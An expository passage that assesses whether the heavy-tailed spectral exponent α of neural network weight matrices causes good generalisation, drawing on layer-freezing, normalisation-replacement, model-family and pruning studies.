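Martin and Hinrichs ran a different kind of intervention on their own three-layer digit network by training one layer and freezing the others. When they trained only the first layer, networks with different learning rates all followed a single curve, along which test error fell almost linearly with α until α reached 2. When they trained every layer, each learning rate had its own curve, so the same α in the first layer corresponded to different test errors. However, α and test error both change as training proceeds, so plotting test error against training time would show a similar relationship to the single curve.

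The result of training only the second layer was harder to reconcile with the theory. The first layer, by far the larger of the two, kept its random starting values, yet the test error still fell to slightly over 3 per cent. The trained layer's α fell to about 1.5 and then rose again while the error continued to fall. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that when one layer is undertrained, others may overtrain to compensate and end up with an α below 2. This explanation is plausible here, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a low α in one layer can then be a response to a high α in another.

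### Heavier tails and a worse model

A change to the architecture can both lower α and harm the model. Language models normally contain *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) replaced it with Dynamic Tanh, an S-shaped function that limits how large a signal can get. The experiments used five sizes of GPT-2-style model, trained on either one million or 118 million tokens (words or parts of words). Each entry for α gives the mean with normalisation first, then the mean without it.

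| Parameters | α, 1M tokens | Change in loss | α, 118M tokens | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 5.37 → 3.14 | −27.3% | 4.18 → 2.76 | +18.8% |
| 124 million | 5.42 → 3.77 | −9.6% | 4.27 → 3.25 | +12.8% |
| 354 million | 5.06 → 4.30 | +4.3% | 4.14 → 3.71 | +13.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 6.29 → 5.66 | +2.1% | 5.24 → 4.59 | +10.4% |
| 3.78 billion | 6.02 → 6.05 | +1.7% | 5.44 → 4.04 | +27.9% |

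Loss is measured on text outside the training set, so a higher loss means a worse model. The replacement lowered α in nine of the ten comparisons but improved the model in only two of those nine. With 118 million tokens, the model with the smaller α was worse at every size. At the largest size, 92 per cent of layers were in the power-law range without normalisation, compared with 64 per cent with it. The model without normalisation therefore looked healthier, but its loss was 28 per cent higher.

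That last figure is less certain than the others. It comes from three pairs of training runs, and its p-value after correction for the study's 19 comparisons is 0.078, just above the usual threshold for significance. The spectra at every size come from one run each. The 19 per cent penalty in the smallest model remains significant after the correction (p = 0.020), but the theory can partly explain it. Only 65 per cent of that model's layers counted as being in the power-law range although its mean α was 2.76, so many of the others must have been below 2. Martin and Hinrichs would interpret those layers as overtrained. That explanation does not apply to the three middle sizes, where 85 to 94 per cent of the layers were in range.

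Verma argues that the result occurs because limiting the signals imposes structure on the weights instead of letting it emerge from learning. Measurements inside the networks support this. At the three smaller sizes, the activations effectively used 43 to 61 per cent fewer directions when the signals were limited. Slower training does not fully explain the gap, because in the two smallest models a normal network whose training was stopped at about the same loss still used about 50 per cent more directions.

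All these models were far from fully trained, with fewer than two tokens per parameter instead of the usually recommended 20 or so. The penalty might shrink with more training, but a user who relied on α to find out which model needed more training would still have picked the wrong one. The example doesn't prove that heavier tails do harm, because the replacement changed much else about the networks. It does show that a change unrelated to learning more can lower α.

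### Families of models

In surveys of public models, shared ancestry could also be a common cause of spectral shape and good generalisation. Most public language models are modified versions of a few base models, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, found that they could identify a model's base from α. They computed α for every weight matrix from the larger half of its eigenvalues, and recorded how α varied with depth for each type of matrix. They then matched each of 128 modified models to whichever of eight base models had the most similar profile, and 126 of the matches were correct.

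The profile hardly changes after pretraining. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, including two adapted to Chinese, had similarity scores of at least 0.97 with the original, where 1 means that the profiles rank the layers identically. Most models from other families scored between 0.60 and 0.77, although the first Llama scored 0.92. Fine-tuning can therefore change what a model is good at while barely changing α. Comparing families doesn't isolate the effect of α either, because families also differ in their data, computing budgets and developers, any of which could affect both the spectra and performance.

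The same study used the profiles to predict benchmark scores for 499 public models. It predicted each model's score as a weighted average of the scores of the three models with the most similar profiles. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the models scored between 23 and 71 per cent, the average error was about two points. The method never runs the model, but on this benchmark it did better than a rival method that does.

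However, the α profile could predict scores without having anything to do with quality. The team split the models at random into those with known scores and those to predict, so closely related models could appear in both groups. Suppose a new variant of some base model has three siblings that score 45, 46 and 47. If the method can identify the siblings from the variant's profile, it predicts about 46, and it would do so equally well if α were an arbitrary serial number shared by every model in a family. To test whether the profile reflects quality or only family membership, one would have to hold out whole families, or predict which of several siblings is best.

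This matters less for the contest networks, where α tracked accuracy among networks of the same depth that differed only in their training settings. For those networks, the possible common causes of α and accuracy are the training settings.

### Using α to steer training and pruning

Engineers have used α in ways that look like tests of whether spectral shape causes good generalisation. Mason-Williams and colleagues list methods that use spectral measures to set a separate learning rate or weight decay for each layer, to decide when to stop training, to choose where to add trainable parts when adapting a model, and to decide how heavily to prune each layer (delete some of its weights). AlphaPruning, a 2024 method that Mahoney helped develop, prunes language models this way. The reasoning is that if a high α means a layer has learned little, a pruning program can delete more of its weights,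 and a training program can give it a higher learning rate to help it catch up.

If a method of this sort beats pruning every layer equally, that would show that layers differ in how much they can lose, and that α contains some information about which can lose most. But simpler information might work as well. In the vision transformer, randomising one of the main attention matrices reduced performance by 1.3 points, while randomising the first matrix of a feed-forward block reduced it by about 26. A rule based only on the type of each matrix would therefore have a large advantage over equal pruning, so the fair comparison for α is with a rule like that. Hu and colleagues usually got better pruning results when they corrected α for matrix proportions, which suggests that the uncorrected α partly reflected how elongated each matrix was.

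Pruning gains show how a finished network responds to damage, so they don't explain why the undamaged network generalises. Layer-wise learning rates are more relevant because they change training itself, but a gain from them would have two possible explanations. The new rates might help by making the spectral tails heavier, or they might help the lagging layers learn, with α serving only to identify those layers. To separate the explanations, one could assign the same set of learning rates using another sign of slow progress, such as how far each layer has moved from its starting weights. If the gain is just as large, the spectrum only indicated which layers were lagging and did not cause the improvement.

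The most direct intervention would be to reward the network for a low α during training. Martin and Hinrichs advise against this because they regard α as an after-the-fact measure of how much a layer has regularised itself. They also point out that the easiest way to get a heavy-tailed spectrum is to make a few individual weights enormous, which is not how good networks get theirs. In a ReLU network, an optimiser could reach the target α even more easily by rescaling hidden units, which would leave the function unchanged. Their advice is sound, but in giving it they concede most of the critics' case, because if a low α itself caused good generalisation, how the network reached it would matter less.
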